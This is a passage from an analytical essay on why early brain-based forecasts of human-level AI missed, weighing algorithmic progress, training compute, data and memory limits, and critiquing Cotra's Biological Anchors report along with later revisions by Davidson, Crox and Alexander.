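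The lowest estimate comes from a controlled experiment. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined model designs and training texts from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Together, the newer designs and texts cut the computing needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better text cut it by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of only 3.7.

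If data matters that much, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gain. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from almost everything. They also think the new designs were valuable mainly because they let developers use more computing power without training breaking down, a benefit their measure doesn't capture.

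Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024, a little over threefold a year. But the training compute of the best-performing models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the study period, and compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Better methods did much more to make small models good than to improve the best ones.

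### Do the gains depend on scale?

Ho noticed that a tenfold yearly gain, as in the fast estimates, would make the language model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain that. One possible explanation is better data. Another is that some methods save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones.

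Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with various improvements removed. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times.

They then compared the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the training runs got larger. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. About 88% of that gain, measured in doublings, came from two changes whose value grew with scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain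 over the same period might be only twentyfold.

The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on the model used for comparison. If developers keep training larger transformers of the same design, without inventing anything, their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with a simpler transformer.

The evidence for this is still thin. The largest models in the experiment had 29 million parameters, and the headline figure is an extrapolation to training runs many thousands of times larger. Epoch AI also points out that AI improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. Several earlier studies found that changes in design barely affected how performance improves with scale.

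A newer result supports Gundlach's team. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) describe a design that matched a version of GPT-3 with about 1/20 of the computing, and its advantage also grew with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests why methods whose advantage grows with scale may be common. Developers were building ever larger models, so they looked for methods that suited them. If the amount of computing had been fixed, they might have found other methods that made better use of small training runs.

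### Did the methods need fast computers?

A defender of Moravec can reply that software was late because hardware was late. Karpathy's test shows how much speed affects research. At three days per attempt, a researcher in 1989 could train the digit network about 120 times a year. Karpathy's laptop could complete 120 training runs in about three hours.

Some methods also look useless until computers are fast enough. Epoch AI gives the example of training a model to reason step by step, which would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. Small experiments can also make methods look better than they are. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

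Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that more computing power makes good methods easier to recognize. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. In a small experiment, a transformer might look no better than a well-tuned LSTM.

But finding a method can take much less computing than getting the full benefit from it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that researchers often first identify such methods in small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two recent language models and estimates the computing used to develop each. Half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips.

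Eight H100s are very little hardware by 2025 standards, but they would have been a lot in 2005. Their combined top speed is about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 28 times Blue Gene/L's measured speed on 64-bit numbers. Barnett's result suggests that today's developers could keep finding new methods without enormous computers, but it doesn't show that researchers in 2005 could have found the same methods.

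History suggests that both hardware and software were bottlenecks. Backpropagation was known for decades before computers were fast enough to demonstrate its value. But the transformer also required a new idea, which faster computers made easier to discover and more valuable. That idea came in 2017, 12 years after the fastest computer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

### How many years software explains

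One way to count the years is by how long hardware would have taken to make up for the missing methods. The table uses an assumed doubling time of 18 months for computing power.

| Size of training run | Gain from better methods, 2012–2023 | Years of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 20 | 6.5 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 | 18 |
| Average from the 2024 study | 22,000 | 22 |

The first row fits an ordinary researcher in 2005. A desktop computer running at 5 billion operations per second would have needed about three weeks for 10^16 FLOP. The second row fits someone with the best computer in the world, Blue Gene/L, which would have needed about 18 months at full speed for a run of that size. AI researchers seldom had access to such machines. The third row probably overstates the gain, because some of the improvement attributed to methods in the underlying study came from larger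 training runs.

An error in the brain estimate leaves at least eight of the 21 years since 2005 unexplained. Missing software could account for most of those eight years on the lowest count, and for all of them on the others. These counts stop in 2023 and leave out later training in step-by-step reasoning, which Ho and a colleague estimated to be equivalent to about another tenfold gain in computing, or five more years. If human-level AI needs methods that nobody has found yet, the delay from software is longer still, by an amount that can't be calculated from a doubling time.

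The years of delay due to missing methods can't simply be added to the three to 13 that a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power might explain. Each count holds the other problem fixed, but faster computers would also have helped researchers find some of the missing methods sooner.

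## Was operations per second the wrong thing to measure?

Operations per second is a sensible measure of the computing needed to run a finished AI, but producing one was the harder task, and that takes a large total amount of computing. In October 2005 Blue Gene/L was fast enough to run GPT-3 but would have needed 38 years to train it. Supercomputers first matched the brain's speed 12 to 14 years before any training run matched the computing a brain does in 30 years. Total computing is a better measure, but it still doesn't explain the whole delay. At Carlsmith's brain estimate, the largest training runs passed the 30-year total in about 2022, and human-level AI did not arrive then.

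### Running a mind and producing one

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, its training took

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

At 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, Blue Gene/L could perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in a year. At that rate, training the model would have taken 38 years. Running the finished model takes far less computation. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, the machine had enough raw speed to produce more than 700 tokens per second.

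Nobody would start a 38-year training run, since Epoch AI estimates that training for longer than about nine months makes little economic sense. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a developer in 2005 who wanted GPT-3 as soon as possible should have waited six years for a faster computer and then trained for two. The model would have been ready in early 2014, assuming the developer already had the methods and the training text.

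The same arithmetic works for a brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. A computer that only matches the brain's speed would also need 30 years. To finish in three months, it would have to run at about 10^17 FLOP/s.

That factor of more than 100 is the same for every brain estimate, because 30 years is 120 times as long as three months. It equals about seven doublings, which would take seven to ten years at the doubling times of the 1990s.

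Bostrom's plan to let a machine learn as a child does, from human adults and the objects around it, meant a delay between matching the brain's speed and matching its abilities. A machine that matched the brain's speed in 2005 and learned at a child's pace would have had 21 years of experience by 2026. Bostrom noted that an AI would think faster on faster hardware, but the adults teaching it would still talk at the usual speed.

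### What AI researchers could afford

The forecasts followed the fastest or the cheapest computers, but for a long time AI researchers used neither. Moravec complained that between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew 100,000-fold while the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. Researchers kept moving to cheaper machines instead of faster ones, from $10 million computers in the mid-1960s to $1 million computers in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their machines sped up only after 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

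Moravec told Hanson that all the money spent on AI computers over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Most supercomputers went to nuclear weapons laboratories or codebreakers. Blue Gene/L, for example, belonged to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

Training records show how little computing AI received. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable AI systems going back to 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, in line with Moore's law, and the trend reached only 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a typical system. Blue Gene/L, which had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power five years earlier, could do that much in less than a second. The early trend comes from just 19 systems, but a version that runs to 2011 ends at 3 × 10^15 FLOP, which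 is still only 12 seconds of work for Blue Gene/L.

Growth then sped up sharply, with training compute doubling about every six months from 2010 to 2022. In late 2015, companies began a separate series of much larger runs, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. By early 2022, these had reached about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, 4 billion times the 2010 figure. Computing per dollar grows only about 56-fold in 12 years if it doubles every 2.07 years, so most of the increase came from developers using far more hardware for much longer.

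AI developers now have the money that Moravec's colleagues lacked. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

Bostrom partly accounted for budgets in 2000, when he began asking how much computing power $100 million would buy. But he still measured that power in operations per second, and $100 million of hardware brings AI closer only if someone uses it to develop AI.

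### Memory and communication

A computer also has to store and move data. Of the two, early forecasters thought mainly about storage. Moravec recalled that in the 1970s AI needed "enormously more memory" as well as speed. Bostrom assumed that each synapse stores about one byte and handles 100 signals a second, so a simulation needs at least 100 operations per second for each byte of memory. Computers typically offered only about one, so he concluded that speed would be the bottleneck.

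He did not consider how fast a computer can read its memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example of 20 H100 chips running a 1.6-terabyte model. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the model from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic speed. Companies reduce this waste by answering many users at once, so each reading produces many tokens.

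Moravec knew from experience that slow communication can also waste a machine's speed. In 1992 he tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He rearranged the program in half a dozen ways, but delays in passing data between processors kept it to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

Because these limits matter, Epoch AI now has an index of chip performance that includes memory and communication. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who looked only at FLOP/s would have missed more than a third of the growth in agent capacity, measured in doublings.

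Still, memory and communication explain little of the wait after 2005. They matter most when a model answers one user at a time. Training processes many pieces of text together, so each read from memory supports much more arithmetic. Training GPT-3 on Blue Gene/L would have taken 38 years even with no delays in moving data.

### Training data

Hanson objected in 1998 that many AI researchers had deliberately avoided problems such as vision and speech, which needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program contained. Moravec replied that human intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

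He was about right on the terabytes, since GPT-3's training text comes to 1.2 terabytes at roughly four characters per token. Collecting that much data was far beyond the methods of the 1990s. For Sphinx II, a speech recognition program that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, researchers recorded hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

A machine also couldn't have learned this much from conversation. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words, or 440 million tokens, in 30 years. GPT-3 was trained on nearly 700 times as many tokens.

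By 2005, however, the web could supply the text. In 2006 Google published statistics on word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a year on Blue Gene/L would have been enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 165 billion tokens. Somebody would still have had to clean the text and know how to use it.

Data has since grown along with computing. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reports that the datasets for language models double every eight months. Training compute already reflects this growth because it depends on both the number of tokens and the size of the model.

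### The old forecast with a lifetime total

We can redo Bostrom's 1998 forecast using the total computing a brain does in 30 years. The third column of the table starts where he did, with a December 1997 supercomputer that ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and gives the year when a machine could perform that total in three months. The next column gives the first supercomputer on the TOP500 list that could have done it in under four months.

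| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 30-year total (FLOP) | Forecast at 12- and 18-month doubling | First capable supercomputer | First known training run that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 2011 and 2017 | November 2011 | 2017 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2014 and 2022 | June 2018 | About early 2022 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 2017 and 2027 | June 2022 | 2023 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 2021 and 2032 | None by November 2026 | February 2025 |

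The run in the first row trained AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind Go program. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis in which GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The date in the second row comes from their trend for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and identifies Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP.

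For Bostrom's range of brain estimates, this method gives dates from 2011 to 2032, instead of his 2004 to 2024. The new dates fit what happened in AI much better. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, nothing changed in general AI. The largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

But the lifetime total has also missed as a forecast of human-level AI. Training DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model from 2024, took 10^24 FLOP, the same as a brain's lifetime total at Carlsmith's estimate, and the model was nowhere near able to do most people's jobs. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times the lifetime total at Carlsmith's estimate and five times the total at Bostrom's upper figure.

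More training compute does not reliably make a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training on text.

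Producing a model also takes more computing than its final training run uses. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A child's brain develops without earlier trial versions, unless we count evolution.

Some developers have started to publish pretraining loss, a measure of results rather than computing. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

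### Did abilities arrive on the brain's schedule?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, is among those who argue that AI gained each ability at about the time its training compute matched the computation done by the part of the brain responsible for that ability. If so, the brain was a good guide, and forecasters only needed to compare total computation instead of operations per second.

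Language fits the claim well. If a tenth of the brain deals with language, that part performs 10^23 FLOP in 30 years, using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Training GPT-3, the first model to write fluently on almost any subject, took three times as much.

Go also fits the pattern. A professional who practices for 30,000 hours spends about 10^8 seconds on the game, during which the whole brain performs 10^23 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used twice that in training, though it became far stronger than any professional.

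For vision, the answer depends on how much of the brain and how many years we count. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012. If 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain does comparable work, as Carlsmith guessed, that part performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP in 30 years, or 200 to 2,000 times as much as AlexNet's training. If we count only the first three years of life, it performs 20 to 200 times as much. If we count the whole visual system over 30 years and assume it takes up a fifth of the brain, the ratio is 400,000. A defender of the measure could reply that AlexNet's vision was much worse than a person's, so it should have needed less computation.

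Training compute does not explain Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. Deep Blue used almost none, because its programmers supplied its knowledge of chess with help from grandmasters.

Rapid growth in computing also makes it easy to find abilities that arrived about when the brain comparison predicted, even if the comparison is wrong. Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it increases 100-fold in less than three years. If an ability needed 100 times as much computing as the brain comparison implies, it would arrive less than three years late, and the forecast might still look like a success.

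GPT-3 and the brain also reach similar totals of computation in very different ways. GPT-3's training took about 10^12 FLOP per token. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and takes in 440 million tokens in 30 years performs more than 2 × 10^15 FLOP per token, although it does much else besides process language. GPT-3 made up for using far less computation per token by training on far more tokens. Substituting data for computation in this way may work poorly for abilities such as running a business or controlling a robot, where there is much less recorded experience to learn from.

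The whole brain is the hardest test of the claim. By Cannell's reasoning, AI should have matched most human abilities soon after 2022. It has matched many of them, so his reasoning did much better than the speed-based forecasts. But the comparison gives at best a rough date for when an ability becomes possible, and people have mostly made the comparison after seeing which abilities AI had gained.

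### Could anyone have chosen the better measure in 2000?

Forecasters had brain estimates and knew how long people take to grow up, which was all they needed for the calculation. Bostrom had warned that training time rises steeply with the size of a network. The factory computers that Moravec wanted for training, at 1,000 times a humanlike robot's 10^14 ops, could perform 10^24 operations in under four months, but he didn't use them to set a date.

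It was less obvious which total to use. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and an AI might have to make up for that as well. Moravec told Hanson that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than 10^18 "survival experiments". If each one was a month in the life of a housefly, whose nervous system he rated at 100 MIPS, the total comes to about 3 × 10^32 operations, roughly 300 million times the lifetime figure. At the doubling times of the 1990s, computers would need another 28 to 42 years to close that gap. Moravec thought engineers had already repeated much of evolution's work, but he had no way to say how much. Ajeya Cotra faced the same choice in her 2020 forecast, which did use training compute.

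Forecasters needed the right growth rate as well as the right total. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the trend in Sevilla and colleagues' data would have expected training runs to reach 10^24 FLOP in 2067. Training runs reached that level about 45 years sooner because companies began to spend far more on AI. Extrapolating from the fastest supercomputers gives 2014 to 2022, which is much closer, but AI researchers in 2000 couldn't get time on those machines and had no clear prospect of getting it.

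A careful forecaster in 2000 could have seen that matching the brain's speed was only the first step, and could have added seven to ten years for training. But they could only have known in hindsight that the right total would be roughly 30 years of one brain's computing.

### How many years the wrong measure explains

A supercomputer reached Moravec's 10^14 operations per second in June 2005, and the first training run of 10^23 FLOP came 12 years later, in 2017. With Carlsmith's 10^15, the corresponding gap is nearly 14 years, from June 2008 to about early 2022.

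Each gap has two parts. Supercomputers needed six years in the first case and ten in the second to become fast enough to do a lifetime of computing in a few months. It then took another six years in the first case and four in the second before anyone used that much computing to train an AI. This later delay came from money and priorities, and it has since disappeared. Developers reached 10^26 FLOP on their own clusters before any machine on the TOP500 list could have done that much computing in four months.

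Correcting the brain estimate to 10^15 operations per second accounts for three of the 21 years between 2005 and 2026, and counting total operations over a lifetime instead of speed accounts for nearly 14 more. The remaining time, almost five years, has passed since the largest training runs exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The wrong measure could explain those years too if human-level AI needs more training than anyone has yet done.

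The 14 years overlap heavily with the delay caused by missing software. GPT-3 needed only 3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developers had the transformer and other recent methods. With 2012 methods, they would have needed far more, and a lifetime of computing would have produced a much weaker model.

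## Did the 2020 Biological Anchors report fix the method?

The 2020 report Biological Anchors fixed several faults in the earlier forecasts, but its own forecast now looks too late rather than too early. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, estimated the computing needed to train an AI system instead of the computing needed to run one. She also allowed for better algorithms and bigger budgets, and gave probabilities instead of a single date. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Neither date has passed, but AI methods, measured in doublings, have improved about four times as fast as she assumed, and she may also have overestimated how much training AI needs.

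### What Cotra set out to date

Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020 she pictured a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, which is close to human-level AI. Epoch AI explains that she substituted the narrower question of when a developer could afford to train a single model with that much impact.

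Cotra estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020, which is Q in the notation used earlier. She then projected how soon C would reach Q as falling prices and larger budgets raised C and better methods lowered Q.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. She guessed that an AI model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for someone reading. A model that used this much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, judging by the networks of 2020, or 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

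To get from the size of the model to its training compute, she multiplied three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples.

Experiments with language models suggested that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many training examples.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of an example, which is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A language model gets feedback after every token, while a model learning to run a company might get none for years. Cotra considered examples from one second to 32 years long and divided this range into short, medium and long tasks. Her median for short tasks is 32 seconds. At 10^16 FLOP per second and with about 3 × 10^13 examples, the total is 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or roughly 10^31 FLOP.

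These three versions of a brain-sized network are half of her six anchors. The other three are based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes in 32 years, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short tasks | Brain-sized network; examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
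| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium tasks | Brain-sized network; examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long tasks | Brain-sized network; examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

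By Carlsmith's estimate, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. Cotra thought an AI would need about 1,000 times more, because GPT-3 had needed far more text than a person takes in over a lifetime and because babies may be born with knowledge that a model has to learn. She also argued that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would already have spent the roughly $10 million that much computing cost and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out totals below 10^23 and discounted those up to 10^27, which raised the lifetime median to 10^28.

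To estimate the computation performed over evolution, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, they would perform 10^41 FLOP. That is about 300 million times the figure that follows from Moravec's count of "survival experiments", because she included every animal alive.

Cotra based her weights on how much of human ability she thought takes long experience to learn. She called the long-task anchor a "naive default" but thought developers would find ways around it, such as breaking a long job into short pieces. She considered the medium-task anchor most likely. Roughly half of her probability therefore lies below 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 30 billion times what a brain computes in a lifetime.

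### When could anyone afford it?

Cotra's growth assumptions were much simpler. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her other assumptions. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost would double every two years until 2040. It would then level off at about 1% of the largest economy's output, which would grow about 3% a year. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

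A simplified version of the calculation shows how these numbers lead to a date near 2050. In 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. If the requirement halves every three years, the 3 × 10^34 FLOP needed with 2020 methods would have fallen to about 10^34 by then. The remaining gap is a factor of 24 million, or 24.5 doublings. Until 2040, effective compute would go through

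1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 = 1.23 doublings a year,

from spending, prices and algorithms respectively. That closes 18.5 doublings in 15 years. After 2040, with spending almost flat, the last six take nearly eight years, which gives a date of about 2048.

Cotra's full model used the whole range of requirements. According to Epoch AI, it gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years because regulation or other obstacles might intervene. She thought they were too low for later decades because researchers might have found other routes to transformative AI by then. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports a median of 2090 for the conservative version and 2040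 for the aggressive one.

### What it corrected

The most important correction was the shift to training compute, because earlier forecasts had predicted when machines would be able to run a mind, not necessarily train one. Cotra used the brain's speed as only one input to her estimate of the total computation needed for training. She also forecast training budgets separately, whereas earlier forecasters had tracked either the fastest supercomputer or the machine $1,000 could buy.

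She also treated software more explicitly than Moravec or Bostrom did. She gave a rate for algorithmic progress that other people could compare with data and replace, which made her error easy to find later.

The probability distribution was only a partial improvement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's estimates of the training requirement cover more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent most of her time on them and relatively little on the growth rates. Each growth rate was a single number for a given anchor. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, warned that this made the model overconfident. If the rate of algorithmic progress was wrong, all the dates would be wrong in the same direction.

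### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022). She raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from the 15% she gave in 2020 to 35%, and put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reason was that she now thought developers would not need to train a universal worker directly, because an AI that could do most of the work of AI research would soon produce AI that could do everything else. If such a system made research ten times faster, a decade of remaining work would take a year. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough. She also added an anchor for simply scaling up GPT-3.

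She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, by nearly a factor of ten. Newer chips were about 2.5 times better than the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than she had assumed, and developers used their chips about 1.5 times more efficiently than she had assumed.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, by contrast, implied a later date for human-level AI under Cotra's method. It found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, which is faster than she had assumed. Because she had based the size of her model on the brain, the model now needed more data and a larger training run. A reader objected that a more efficient way to train should never make AI arrive later. The objection is reasonable, because developers could respond to the finding by training a smaller model on more data, as many did.

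Cotra did not directly raise her rate of algorithmic progress, although she expected growing investment to speed it up. So most of the ten-year shift came from other parts of the model.

### Davidson's model and the 2025 recalculation

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that adds feedback. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, investment in it rises, and AI does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Davidson measured progress by the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that the feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The interactive version's default scenario reaches full automation in about 2040.

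Two years later John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data. He replaced the growth rates for computing and algorithms with Epoch AI's measurements, and he cut the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, both counted with 2022 methods. To get the lower figure, he estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's model to work out how much more effective compute the remaining tasks would take.

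| Changes to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

After adding scenarios in which growth slows, Crox settled on about 2030. The 2.5% is a rough guess, and he acknowledged that 0.25% or 15% would change the date substantially. His most aggressive scenario had AI doing every task by the end of 2026, a forecast that is about to prove wrong.

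### How fast did effective compute grow?

In 2026, Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast and concluded that its growth rate was the problem. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200%.

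Crox gives different figures, about 12-fold actual growth a year against an assumed 2.5-fold. The two actual rates differ because Crox's total implies that physical computing grew about fourfold a year, while Alexander uses 3.6. Both multiply that growth by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.

The assumed growth rates are further apart. Crox's figure of 2.5-fold a year comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. Alexander's essay gives 3.6 both as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and as the actual growth in physical computing, so one of these figures may be a mistake. Cotra's inputs fit 2.5 better. In the simplified calculation above, effective compute grows from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 3 × 10^34 in about 2048, an average of 2.5-fold a year.

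Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI as twelve orders of magnitude. At g-fold growth per year, closing it takes 12 / log10(g) years.

| Source of the rates | Assumed growth per year | Years to cross | Actual growth per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6 | 22 | 10.7 | 12 |
| Crox | 2.5 | 30 | 12 | 11 |

Both actual rates, applied from 2020, give a date in the early 2030s. The assumed rates give 2042 and 2050, and the second matches Cotra's median. Whichever pair is right, a seemingly modest difference in yearly growth makes the forecast at least ten years earlier.

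### The image-recognition study

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She knew of only one other systematic study, and it mostly covered older kinds of software. Her colleague Paul Christiano thought that study implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

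Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can work directly on improving. They couldn't do the same for a transformative model because nobody had built one, and such a model might need progress on several problems at once. Cotra was open about the uncertainty, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

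Both the study and Cotra's adjustment to it made the forecast too late. In the study, the computing power required halves every 16 months, which is a 68% efficiency gain each year, far below the 200% that Alexander uses. Measured in doublings, about 70% of the shortfall came from the study and 30% from Cotra slowing the rate further.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and researchers had already found the simplest improvements. Frontier AI had more room to improve. A threefold yearly gain is also close to the recent estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), although other ways of measuring it give very different results.

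The table below uses the simplified calculation to show how much the choice matters. It keeps Cotra's 2020 assumptions about spending and prices and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress and the training requirement.

| Algorithmic progress | Date with medium tasks (3 × 10^34 FLOP) | Date with short tasks (10^31 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 3 years | 2048 | 2035 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months | 2039 | 2032 |
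| Requirement falls threefold a year | 2032 | 2028 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast date from 2048 to 2032. This supports Alexander's conclusion that one bad estimate was enough to spoil an otherwise good forecast.

### Was one parameter really to blame?

The same table also supports an objection to Alexander's account. If Cotra had kept her assumption of slow algorithmic progress but chosen the short-task anchor, her date would have been about 2035. The choice of anchor was a judgment call, and it mattered nearly as much as the growth rate.

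Alexander argues that the anchors made little difference, because the high and low ones cancel out and the total gap in computing power is so large. He is right that using only the medium anchor would barely change the median. But moving from medium to short tasks cuts the requirement by a factor of 3,000. At the growth Cotra assumed, that makes the forecast 13 years earlier. With threefold algorithmic progress, it makes the forecast only four years earlier, so the anchors look unimportant mainly to someone who already assumes the faster rate.

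Crox's results also point to more than one error. Alexander credits the revised date of 2030 to Epoch AI's data, but the new growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the training requirement by a factor of 5,000, based on Crox's guess about how much research AI could do in 2024.

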